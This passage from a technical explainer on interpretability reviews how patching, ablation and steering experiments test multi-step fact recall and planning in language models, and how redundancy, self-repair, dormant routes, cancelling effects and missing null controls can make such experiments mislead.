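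The percentage of the effect that passes through Texas therefore depends on the baseline. It is 6/11 of the total, or 55%, from the Oakland baseline and 4/11, or 36%, from the Dallas baseline. Mueller and colleagues' formula for the indirect effect compares an ordinary run with one where the mediator takes another value, so it gives 6 − 2 = 4 on the Dallas prompt. Both figures are legitimate, and the total is always the direct effect from one baseline plus the indirect effect from the other (7 + 4 or 5 + 6). A paper that reports "the share that passes through Texas" needs to state its baseline.

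A large effect needn't change the answer. With California features, the Dallas prompt still scores 2, so the model still answers "Austin". The Texas features aren't necessary for that answer, although they are sufficient to produce it on the Oakland prompt.

### Holding and swapping the middle step

Two experiments do most of the work in testing a chain:

- The hold test changes the city in the prompt and keeps the state features at their original values.
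- The swap test keeps the city and changes the state features.

If "Dallas" affected the answer only through Texas, changing the city in the hold test would leave the score at 6, and the swap test would lower it to −5. In the invented example, the score falls from 6 to 1 in the hold test and to 2 in the swap test, so "Dallas" affects the answer both through Texas and by another route.

The result depends on what the researcher holds fixed or swaps. A transcoder may capture only part of what the model represents about Texas. If so, the rest changes along with the city during a hold test, and the researcher will wrongly count its effect as direct. Patching the model's whole internal state at one position can instead make the middle step look more important than it is, because that state may also contain the city or even the answer.

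One remedy is to patch between prompts that ask for different facts, as *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) does. For example, one prompt might ask for the telephone code of a university's country, and another for a capital. If a component carries "Japan" from a question about the University of Tokyo, patching it into the capital prompt should produce "Tokyo". If it carries the finished answer instead, the patch should push the model towards Japan's telephone code.

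Ordinary patching also can't confirm a particular route, because every later component that reads the Texas features receives the changed values. Path patching restricts the change to one route. To test the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", a researcher would:

1. Run the Dallas and Oakland prompts and save the internal values.
2. Rerun the Dallas prompt with the Oakland version of the city visible only to the Texas features, and record how those features change.
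3. Rerun the Dallas prompt once more, passing the changed Texas values only to the "say Austin" features.
4. Measure the score.

If ordinary patching of Texas changes the score a lot but path patching barely does, then Texas affects the answer mainly through some route other than "say Austin". But three intermediate layers with 1,000 features each allow a billion routes that use one feature per layer, so researchers can test only the routes they already suspect. Hanna and Ameisen's freezing experiment, described in the first section, is a similar but less demanding test that leaves only the direct route open.

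### Swapping Texas for other places

Lindsey and colleagues ran a version of the swap test on Claude. They first suppressed each group of features separately. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Claude give an answer that wasn't a capital.

To make Claude answer "Sacramento", the researchers swapped in California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. They also tried features for other places, some of which weren't US states. For those that weren't, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. That may be right, but the stronger activation also makes these cases weaker evidence about how Claude normally works.

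The swaps strongly support the claim that state features affect Claude's answer. They also support part of the mediation claim, because they show that Claude can use state features to produce the state's capital. If Claude had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", we would have little reason to expect California features to produce "Sacramento" while the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

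But the swaps don't measure how much "Dallas" contributes directly to the answer. An activated California feature could overpower a direct route that normally has a large effect. A hold test would be more informative. It changes the city to Oakland, keeps the Texas features at their ordinary strength, and measures how much the answer changes.

The evidence that Claude uses a general procedure is weaker. Successful swaps with several places suggest that the step from place to capital isn't specific to Texas. But they all start from the same question about the same city, so they don't show whether Claude finds the state this way for other cities or wordings.

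### Four explanations of a correct answer

A model might answer a two-step question correctly in several ways. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the Dallas prompt.

| Explanation | Is "Texas" readable inside the model? | Hold test: Oakland in the prompt, Texas features kept | Swap test: Dallas in the prompt, California features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps in sequence | Yes | Still "Austin" | "Sacramento" |
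| Direct association | Not necessarily | "Sacramento" | Still "Austin" |
| Parallel routes | Yes | A partial shift to "Sacramento" | A partial shift to "Sacramento" |
| Middle step computed but unused | Yes | "Sacramento" | Still "Austin" |

The swap predictions assume that the California features replace the Texas ones at their ordinary strength, because activating them more strongly could affect the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

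Both tests give the same results for a direct association as for an unused middle step, because in both cases the answer doesn't depend on the state features. The two cases differ on questions whose answers the model can't have memorised. A direct association can't produce the answers to these questions, and a model that computes the middle step without using it will fail even though a researcher can find the middle step inside it.

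### Questions with no memorised answer

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts so that the models could not have already memorised the answers. For example, a model learned separately that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then had to say where Russ's spouse was born. The four models, which included GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance.

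The result changed when only one of the two facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these two-step questions correctly. When asked directly for the real fact, such as who created Scala, it answered correctly about 65% of the time. No text in its training data connected the fictional people to the final answers, so its correct answers are good evidence that it can combine two facts internally.

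Models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, but this is weaker evidence. As Balesni and colleagues point out, such a document also lets the model learn a direct link from the first name to the last.

Newer models do much better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions built from facts that rarely appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Each type of question had many possible answers, so always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions without writing out any reasoning, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4.

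Gemini scored 60% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300, and 46% without them. The numbers carry no useful information but give the model more tokens over which to compute. Greenblatt couldn't formally switch off Gemini's written reasoning and had to work around this, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. Even if it didn't, these results make memorisation unlikely but don't show which internal steps the model used instead.

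Not every model has this ability. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete "Bob was born in the year of". With three candidate years, guessing scores 33%. No model of up to 8 billion parameters reliably beat that before further training. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Finding a two-step chain in Claude is therefore weak evidence that a small model has one, even if the small model also answers "Austin".

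### A middle step that leads nowhere

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, describe the clearest case of a model that computes a middle step and doesn't use it. They trained an eight-layer transformer on individual invented facts about symbols and on two-step questions that combined some of those facts. The model could answer a new two-step question if its second fact had been the second step of a training question, but it failed if it had seen that fact only on its own, however long it trained.

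By the fifth layer, the model had a representation of the middle entity. Zhang and colleagues checked this on questions from the training set by replacing that representation with one of the same entity from a different fact. Late in training, the model still answered correctly. Replacing the representation with random noise made the answers worse, so later layers used it on questions of this kind.

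Zhang and colleagues argue that on the questions the model failed, the later layers couldn't use the middle entity. When the model learned a fact in isolation, the early layers had already retrieved the answer and the later layers only had to turn it into an output, so they weren't trained to look up that fact from a middle entity.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave only the later layers further training, using single facts in the form of internal states and no two-step questions. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. The early layers hadn't changed, so they must already have been supplying a usable middle entity. Anyone who had found that entity in the original model would have been wrong to conclude that it caused the model's answer.

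*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a similar failure. Patching showed that the middle entity didn't connect the two steps on unfamiliar combinations, and the paper proposes adding training examples in which an entity maps to itself. Balesni and colleagues had guessed at the same cause, that a representation that works as the output of one lookup may not work as the input to the next. Their own failures are less clear-cut because the first step may have failed too. When they tried training a model to form the middle entity, it didn't learn to do so on new questions.

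A swap test that fails at one depth could also mean that the researcher intervened too late, after the layers that use the middle step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) inserted the correct middle entity at different depths of two Qwen models. In early-to-middle layers, this raised the score on the second step from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26, not far below the 0.22–0.34 from naming the entity in the question. In late layers it didn't help.

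### Answers that follow the middle step

Several studies have run swap tests on many more questions than the Dallas case. *CaKE* (2025) replaced the middle entity inside Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the answer changed as predicted in more than 80% of cases. This is good evidence that the middle entity affects the answer, but on its own it doesn't show how much the original entity contributed by other routes.

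*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes a stronger test. A looped transformer runs its internal state through the same layers several times. The researchers trained one on chains of ten facts, then replaced the state for an entity partway along a chain with the state from a chain that had started elsewhere. The remaining steps were the same for both chains. The model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 77.3–97.9% of cases, depending on when the researchers made the change. The question still contained the original start of the chain, so this suggests that any direct route from the start to the answer has fairly little effect.

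When they also took states from chains that had reached the *same* entity by different steps, the model kept its original answer in at least 98.3% of cases. The later steps seem to depend on which entity the model has reached and hardly at all on the steps that led to it. This is close to the bottleneck that Mueller considers unlikely in most networks. However, the researchers had trained this model specifically for such chains and tested only cases where they could already read the entities correctly.

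A middle step should also become available before the answer that depends on it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports this order in models trained on multi-step questions. Earlier layers processed earlier entities, and interventions confirmed that the output relied on them.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found a less orderly pattern in ordinary pretrained models. To read entities out of a model's internal states, they copied each state into a second prompt and looked at what the model then wrote. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first middle entity at layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts in parallel and later selects among them.

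This is a problem for any account in which the model works through a long chain one step at a time. But a readable answer might be only a likely guess for that kind of question, rather than one the model has settled on. The order was also less clear in GPT-J, an older model, where the first middle entity in four-step questions appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. On two-step questions like the Dallas one, Liu and colleagues saw no inversion.

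Another useful check is whether a component serves the middle step or just helps answer questions in general. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) proposes a comparison for attention heads. A head that carries the middle entity should matter when the model has to infer that entity, but not when the question names it. In the Dallas case, such a head would matter for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" but not for "the capital of Texas". A head that just helps the model answer questions about capitals would matter for both.

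The same type of intervention can work on one question and fail on a similar one. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model that takes both images and text was shown a Canadian flag and asked for the division containing the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario", but when the researchers changed the components related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". The same type of intervention failed when the question asked for the code of an airport serving the capital. The model may answer the airport question differently, or the intervention may have been too weak to affect the answer through an additional step.

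### Planning ahead

A planned word is a middle step of another kind, because its effects can run through the text that the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

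Suppose a model has "Austin" features as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and removing them stops it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But there would be no reason to think the model had planned backwards, because the word in between, "is", would be natural whatever the capital was called.

The choice between "a" and "an" before "accountant" is a better test. Of the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently chose correctly, while the smallest always chose "a". When a model had chosen correctly, switching off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely but barely affected "a". When a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random features didn't help. The models seem to depend on the plan mainly when the correct word is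 "an", which is less common than "a".

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given that they produced an ordinary rhyme only about 60% of the time. They planned ahead, at least in the sense that features from the first line influenced the last word of the second.

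The change also altered the words leading up to the last one, which could suggest that the model was writing towards the new rhyme. To check, Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines written with and without the change, removed the last word of each, and had the altered model finish both. If the altered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce it when finishing those lines, but it was equally likely to do so with either line.

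The rhyme features affected both the middle of the line and its last word, but the effect on the last word doesn't seem to have passed through the middle. The test might miss subtle preparation, since many lines can end in several ways. The largest models did sometimes plan over a few words. For instance, features for saying "night" were active before one model wrote "in the night", and boosting such features in ordinary prose sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the effect depended heavily on how strongly the researchers boosted them.

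## How interventions can mislead

Removing a feature can leave the model's answer unchanged even when the feature matters, and changing a feature can produce the predicted answer by a route the model never normally takes. Researchers can therefore be wrong when they infer, as they usually do, that the model uses a feature if the answer changes and doesn't use it if the answer stays the same.

### When either route is enough

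Suppose a model has two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one directly from "Dallas". In this invented network, each route carries a signal of 1, but the output can't rise above 1:

output = ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1)

| Texas route (A) | Direct route (B) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two routes is enough to produce an output of 1, removing one leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Mueller argues that interpretability research systematically misses causes like these. When several similar causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing them one at a time won't reveal any of them.

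Two further experiments would expose the problem. The first, joint ablation, removes both routes together. The second starts with both routes off and restores them one at a time, like the denoising experiments described earlier. In this example, restoring either route raises the output from 0 to 1. The restoration experiment needs only one run per route, but it has the opposite weakness, because restoring one route alone would do nothing if the model needed both.

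In milder cases, measuring the logit as well as the answer is enough to detect an intervention's effect. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that models recall facts such as the country of the Colosseum through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. Removing one contribution might leave the right answer in first place, but its logit would still fall. In the invented network, even the logit would stay the same, because the output is capped.

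### Self-repair

In that example, both routes are active in an ordinary run. A model can also have a backup that does little until a researcher removes the main component. McGrath and colleagues called this the "hydra effect" in 2023. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats it as another case in which several causes are each sufficient.

Suppose one attention head adds 4 to the logit of "Austin" and a later head adds 1. When a researcher removes the first head, the later head adds 4 instead of 1. The total falls only from 5 to 4, although the first head was contributing 4. An attribution graph doesn't show this compensation because it describes the ordinary run, in which the later head looks unimportant.

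To detect self-repair, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their original values. The logit then falls by 4 instead of 1, and the difference of 3 is the repair. The drop of 4 measures how much the first head normally contributes, and the drop of 1 measures how much the model depends on having it. A paper that reports only the drop of 1 could easily dismiss a head that normally produces most of the effect.

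### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap looked for redundancy in fact recall by switching off individual neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain fact recall, but less so for anyone whose explanation is a chain with one feature per step. Such a chain may describe only one of several paths, so removing its middle feature may not change the model's output even if the description is correct. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. That may help explain the redundancy, since a neuron in one layer could supply what a neuron in another normally does.

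Switching off enough neurons will make a model get anything wrong, so a researcher who finds that a model loses a fact when a set of neurons is switched off should run two checks. The first is whether the model still gets the fact right with the same number of unrelated neurons switched off. The second is whether switching off the original set leaves unrelated facts intact.

Whole layers can be redundant too. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, repeatedly patched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to find a minimal set of layers that could retrieve a fact about an entity. The sets they found often skipped layers. A minimal set is only one way to retrieve the fact, and a different search might find another.

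### The cost of testing combinations

The obvious response is to remove features in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. The default pruned graph for the acronym prompt had 55 nodes, which give 1,485 pairs, 26,235 groups of three and about 36 quadrillion possible subsets. The problem is much worse for neurons, since by inneratom-ai's measure the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 per token, which would give about 41 billion pairs.

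Researchers therefore test groups they have reason to suspect. In the Dallas case, they could suppress all the Texas features, then suppress those features and the direct route together. This takes little compute, but it finds only redundancy that someone has already thought of.

Removing random halves of the nodes is a less biased alternative. If two nodes are each sufficient, about a quarter of the runs will remove both, so 100 runs should show the effect of losing both about 25 times. Finding the responsible pair then takes more analysis. Removing half the nodes may also break the model for unrelated reasons, so smaller random groups may be more informative, although they include both nodes of a given pair less often.

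### How patching can wake a dormant route

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch only one direction of an internal state. Researchers often find such directions through distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way, regardless of the mechanism that produces the change.

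Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units, with values *x*, 0 and *x*, and computes

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 1 carries the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 can affect the output, but it is always 0 in an ordinary run. In such a run, the input therefore affects the output only through unit 3.

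Suppose a researcher runs the network on input 1 and patches in values from a run on input 5. The researcher can patch along the diagonal between units 1 and 2, which takes the units' sum, 5, from the second run and keeps their difference, 1, from the first. The units' values must then be 3 and 2.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
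| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal between them | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching the diagonal lets information from unit 1, which can't affect the output on its own, change the output through unit 2, which normally carries no information. This gives the same result as patching unit 3, so the diagonal seems to carry the input, even though the patch created the connection between units 1 and 2.

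This can happen in many dimensions of an MLP layer's activation space. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for real examples in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model correctly supplies "Mary". The researchers trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it to capture the order of the names. Earlier research had found that the MLP layer contributes little to this task. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

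| Patch | MLP: reduction in preference | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction in preference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole layer or stream | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The last two rows show the extra experiments that expose a dormant route. The residual-stream direction passes both. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that nothing reads, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding an effective direction in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer normally carries the information.

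### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that it simply reflects how networks spread information over many units, and that the experiments don't show much.

GPT-2 Small picks the right name in about 92% of the test sentences, so Wu and colleagues interpret a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also argue that the preference measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference falls by about 50%, yet the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the answer, so three with an effect of this size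 could change it. Wu and colleagues are right that the effect is modest, but Makelov and colleagues' main point still holds because the contrast between the trained direction and the whole layer doesn't depend on flipping answers.

Another objection concerns an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained to return, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. This is good advice, and Makelov and colleagues did use new names and sentences to test the directions for name order. But in making this objection, Wu and colleagues also concede that a patch can change the fact a model states without revealing where the model stores it.

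The most technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail. Wu and colleagues remove the part of unit 3's direction that has no effect on the copying network's output, and the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, they leave the remaining direction at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining direction to that length restores the output to 5.

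This doesn't fix the check in the copying network, because the misleading diagonal then passes too. The network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer can affect it, and the check turns both patches into the same patch. We therefore can't tell from this example whether the check works in a real MLP layer, which writes to hundreds of dimensions.

The copying network also cannot show which direction is "really" in use because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden units makes the diagonal the genuine direction. They reply that in a language model, the same rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They accept that an MLP layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that this happens in every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

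Both groups agree on the practical point for this example. Wu and colleagues ran their own search and found that the best direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, while the best one in the MLP flipped about 4%. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, it would be a mistake to include a feature from that MLP layer in a chain just because a patch along one direction had some effect.

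### Values the model never normally has

The dormant unit in the copying network took a value that never occurs in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push a model into unusual states, even when each copied number is ordinary on its own. Suppose all normal states lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre.

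They measured the same problem in language models for three methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstruction. Steering can push a state much further, and they note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

An unusual state is harmless if what is unusual about it has no effect on later layers. Otherwise it can trigger computation that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Suppose the "Texas" activation never exceeds 5 on ordinary text, and a later unit computes ReLU("Texas" − 6) and promotes "Austin". On ordinary text, this unit always outputs zero. If a researcher doubles a "Texas" activation from 4 to 8, the unit outputs 2 and the logit of "Austin" rises. The experiment seems to confirm the arrow from "Texas" to "Austin", but part of the effect comes from a unit that is inactive on ordinary text. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm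 depends on the claim being tested. Here it affects only claims about how the model normally gets from "Texas" to "Austin".

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added units of this kind to four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. Each unit computed

ReLU(signal − threshold)

with the threshold set just above the highest signal on any of their test prompts. The added units therefore had no effect on ordinary runs. When an intervention produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen could switch them off and see whether the answer changed back. If it did, the success was false.

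Measuring how far the patched state was from normal states didn't reliably identify false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures ranked a false success as more unusual than a genuine one only 21–46% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. False successes tended to look more normal than genuine ones at the point of intervention.

Checking activity further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it normally has when the model gives that answer. This weakened the new answer if it depended on abnormal activity. When the hidden routes pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, the test ranked false successes above genuine ones 82–100% of the time. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the figure fell to 39–70% on the three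 larger models. A more elaborate version also compared combinations of activations with those in similar ordinary runs, but it helped in only some of these cases.

The planted routes show that this can happen, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction that seemed to carry the genuine information, and about 30% of its remaining successes on a grammar task relied on abnormal activity. This suggests the risk is greatest when researchers search hard for any direction that works. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring, but the test can miss abnormal combinations of neuron activity, and the experiments didn't use transcoder features.

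The simplest extra experiment for a feature chain is to repeat the intervention at several strengths, including ones the feature reaches on ordinary text. If an effect appears only at strengths far beyond that range, as with the "say A" group in the acronym example, the result is weak evidence about the feature's normal role. In such cases, restricting later neurons to their normal ranges is a useful second check.

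### Effects that cancel

Researchers often test a small circuit by removing everything outside it. If the output stays the same, they conclude that the excluded parts don't matter, but this can be wrong because the effects of those parts can cancel. Suppose the circuit contributes 2 to a logit, and two excluded parts contribute +3 and −3. Removing both excluded parts leaves the logit unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it by 3.

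| Part contributing +3 | Part contributing −3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 2 |
| Removed | Removed | 2 |
| Removed | Kept | −1 |
| Kept | Removed | 5 |

Removing both parts leaves the logit at 2, so the circuit looks complete, even though each excluded part has a larger effect than the circuit does. This mistake is more likely when an algorithm chooses what to exclude by searching for the smallest circuit that keeps the output intact, because among thousands of parts it can find important ones whose effects happen to cancel.

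Researchers can catch this cancellation by removing different random subsets of the excluded parts. In this example, two of the four possible subsets reveal it, because they remove only one of the two contributions. Researchers need to check the error in each run, because the average logit over the four subsets is still 2. Partial ablation, which weakens parts without removing them, also works if the parts are weakened by different amounts. Halving both contributions leaves +1.5 and −1.5, which still cancel, but keeping half of the +3 and nine-tenths of the −3 changes the logit to 2 + 1.5 − 2.7 = 0.8.

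### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse language models, in which most of the weights are zero, then pruned them to find small circuits for particular tasks. These circuits are unusually easy to read. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program largely reproduced these results but found signs that the circuits didn't match the models' own computation.

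One test of pruning used prompts that begin with "when", a name and an action, which the model should continue with "he" or "she". The researcher replaced this target with a nonsense rule: "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that followed the rule with over 95% accuracy, even though there was no reason for the model to have learned it. A circuit for the nonsense rule was harder to find, needing about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

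Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In one, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, but in the full model it focused on the name. In another, a node responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model. An analyst who labelled that node from the circuit alone would get its role in the full model backwards.

These differences affected behaviour on new prompts. In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. The researcher pruned the model using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. On those prompts, a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have relied mainly on the second rule, which gives the wrong answer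 there. But when the researcher repeated the pruning from different random starts, many of the circuits failed almost completely on the same-gender prompts.

Normalisation may be part of the explanation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final rescaling step amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can do what once took many. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the rescaling wasn't a complete solution.

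Another researcher, who had seen similar problems in a different method, suggested that ablations cancelling each other out might contribute to the mismatch. The researcher proposed removing random subsets of the excluded nodes, or subsets that an algorithm chooses to do as much damage as possible. The algorithm should choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts. The test is sensible, but the February experiments didn't establish how much of the mismatch came from cancellation.

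The researcher who ran those experiments expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't search directly for a circuit that gives the right output. Ameisen and colleagues also rank nodes by the absolute size of their influence, so contributions of +3 and −3 would both rank highly. Tigges and colleagues likewise removed the weakest neuron activations without searching for a set that preserved the output. Neither method rules out cancellation among the many small contributions it discards. Removing random subsets of those contributions would test for this directly.

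## Control experiments: what would a false story score?

In the experiments with weight-sparse models, pruning found a circuit that followed a nonsense rule with over 95% accuracy. This was a null control. The researcher ran the usual analysis where the claimed mechanism was absent, which showed what score a false explanation could get. Without that comparison, 95% would have looked like strong evidence for a circuit. Labels, groups and interventions in a feature chain need the same kind of comparison.

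### Labels in an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method finds meaningful-looking features in one, they must come from the text, the network's architecture or the method itself.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions used the weights saved before training began. For others, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and either kept or replaced the token embeddings. They then generated and scored automatic labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

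In many settings, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models and narrower in the largest. The scores still carried some information, because they fell close to chance in another control. In that control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token, such as "Dallas", a new random vector every time it appeared.

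This contrast suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature was active on the word "papers", and its automatic label correctly mentioned the word, even though the model had learned nothing about papers.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features in trained models were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. So a feature that is active only on the word "Dallas" is weak evidence of learning, but a feature that is active on Dallas,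 Houston and the Alamo would be harder to explain without learning. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found what trained models learn, not that autoencoders miss it.

### When chance is the wrong comparison

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many tiny regions without correcting for the ones that would pass by chance.

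The paper repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's token vectors. In every layer, they found the main directions along which these averages varied, then tested whether each direction correlated with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Several correlations met the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05.

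Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove these findings. Suppose someone tests 20 directions in each of 13 layers, and none is related to sentiment. At a threshold of 0.05, about 13 of the 260 tests will pass anyway. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 260 ≈ 0.0002

The chance of any false finding is then at most 5%. An analyst who searches hundreds of features for one that tracks "Texas" needs a similar correction.

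Correction doesn't help with the paper's other false finding. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the random network's internal states, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing. This probably isn't luck, because a word like "terrible" leaves a recognisable trace even after passing through random layers, so more data would make the result more certain. Concluding that the network had learned about sentiment would be a mistake, and only a comparison with random networks can reveal it.

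The paper proposes a test for this. Run the same analysis on a number of randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks it can go as low as 0.0099.

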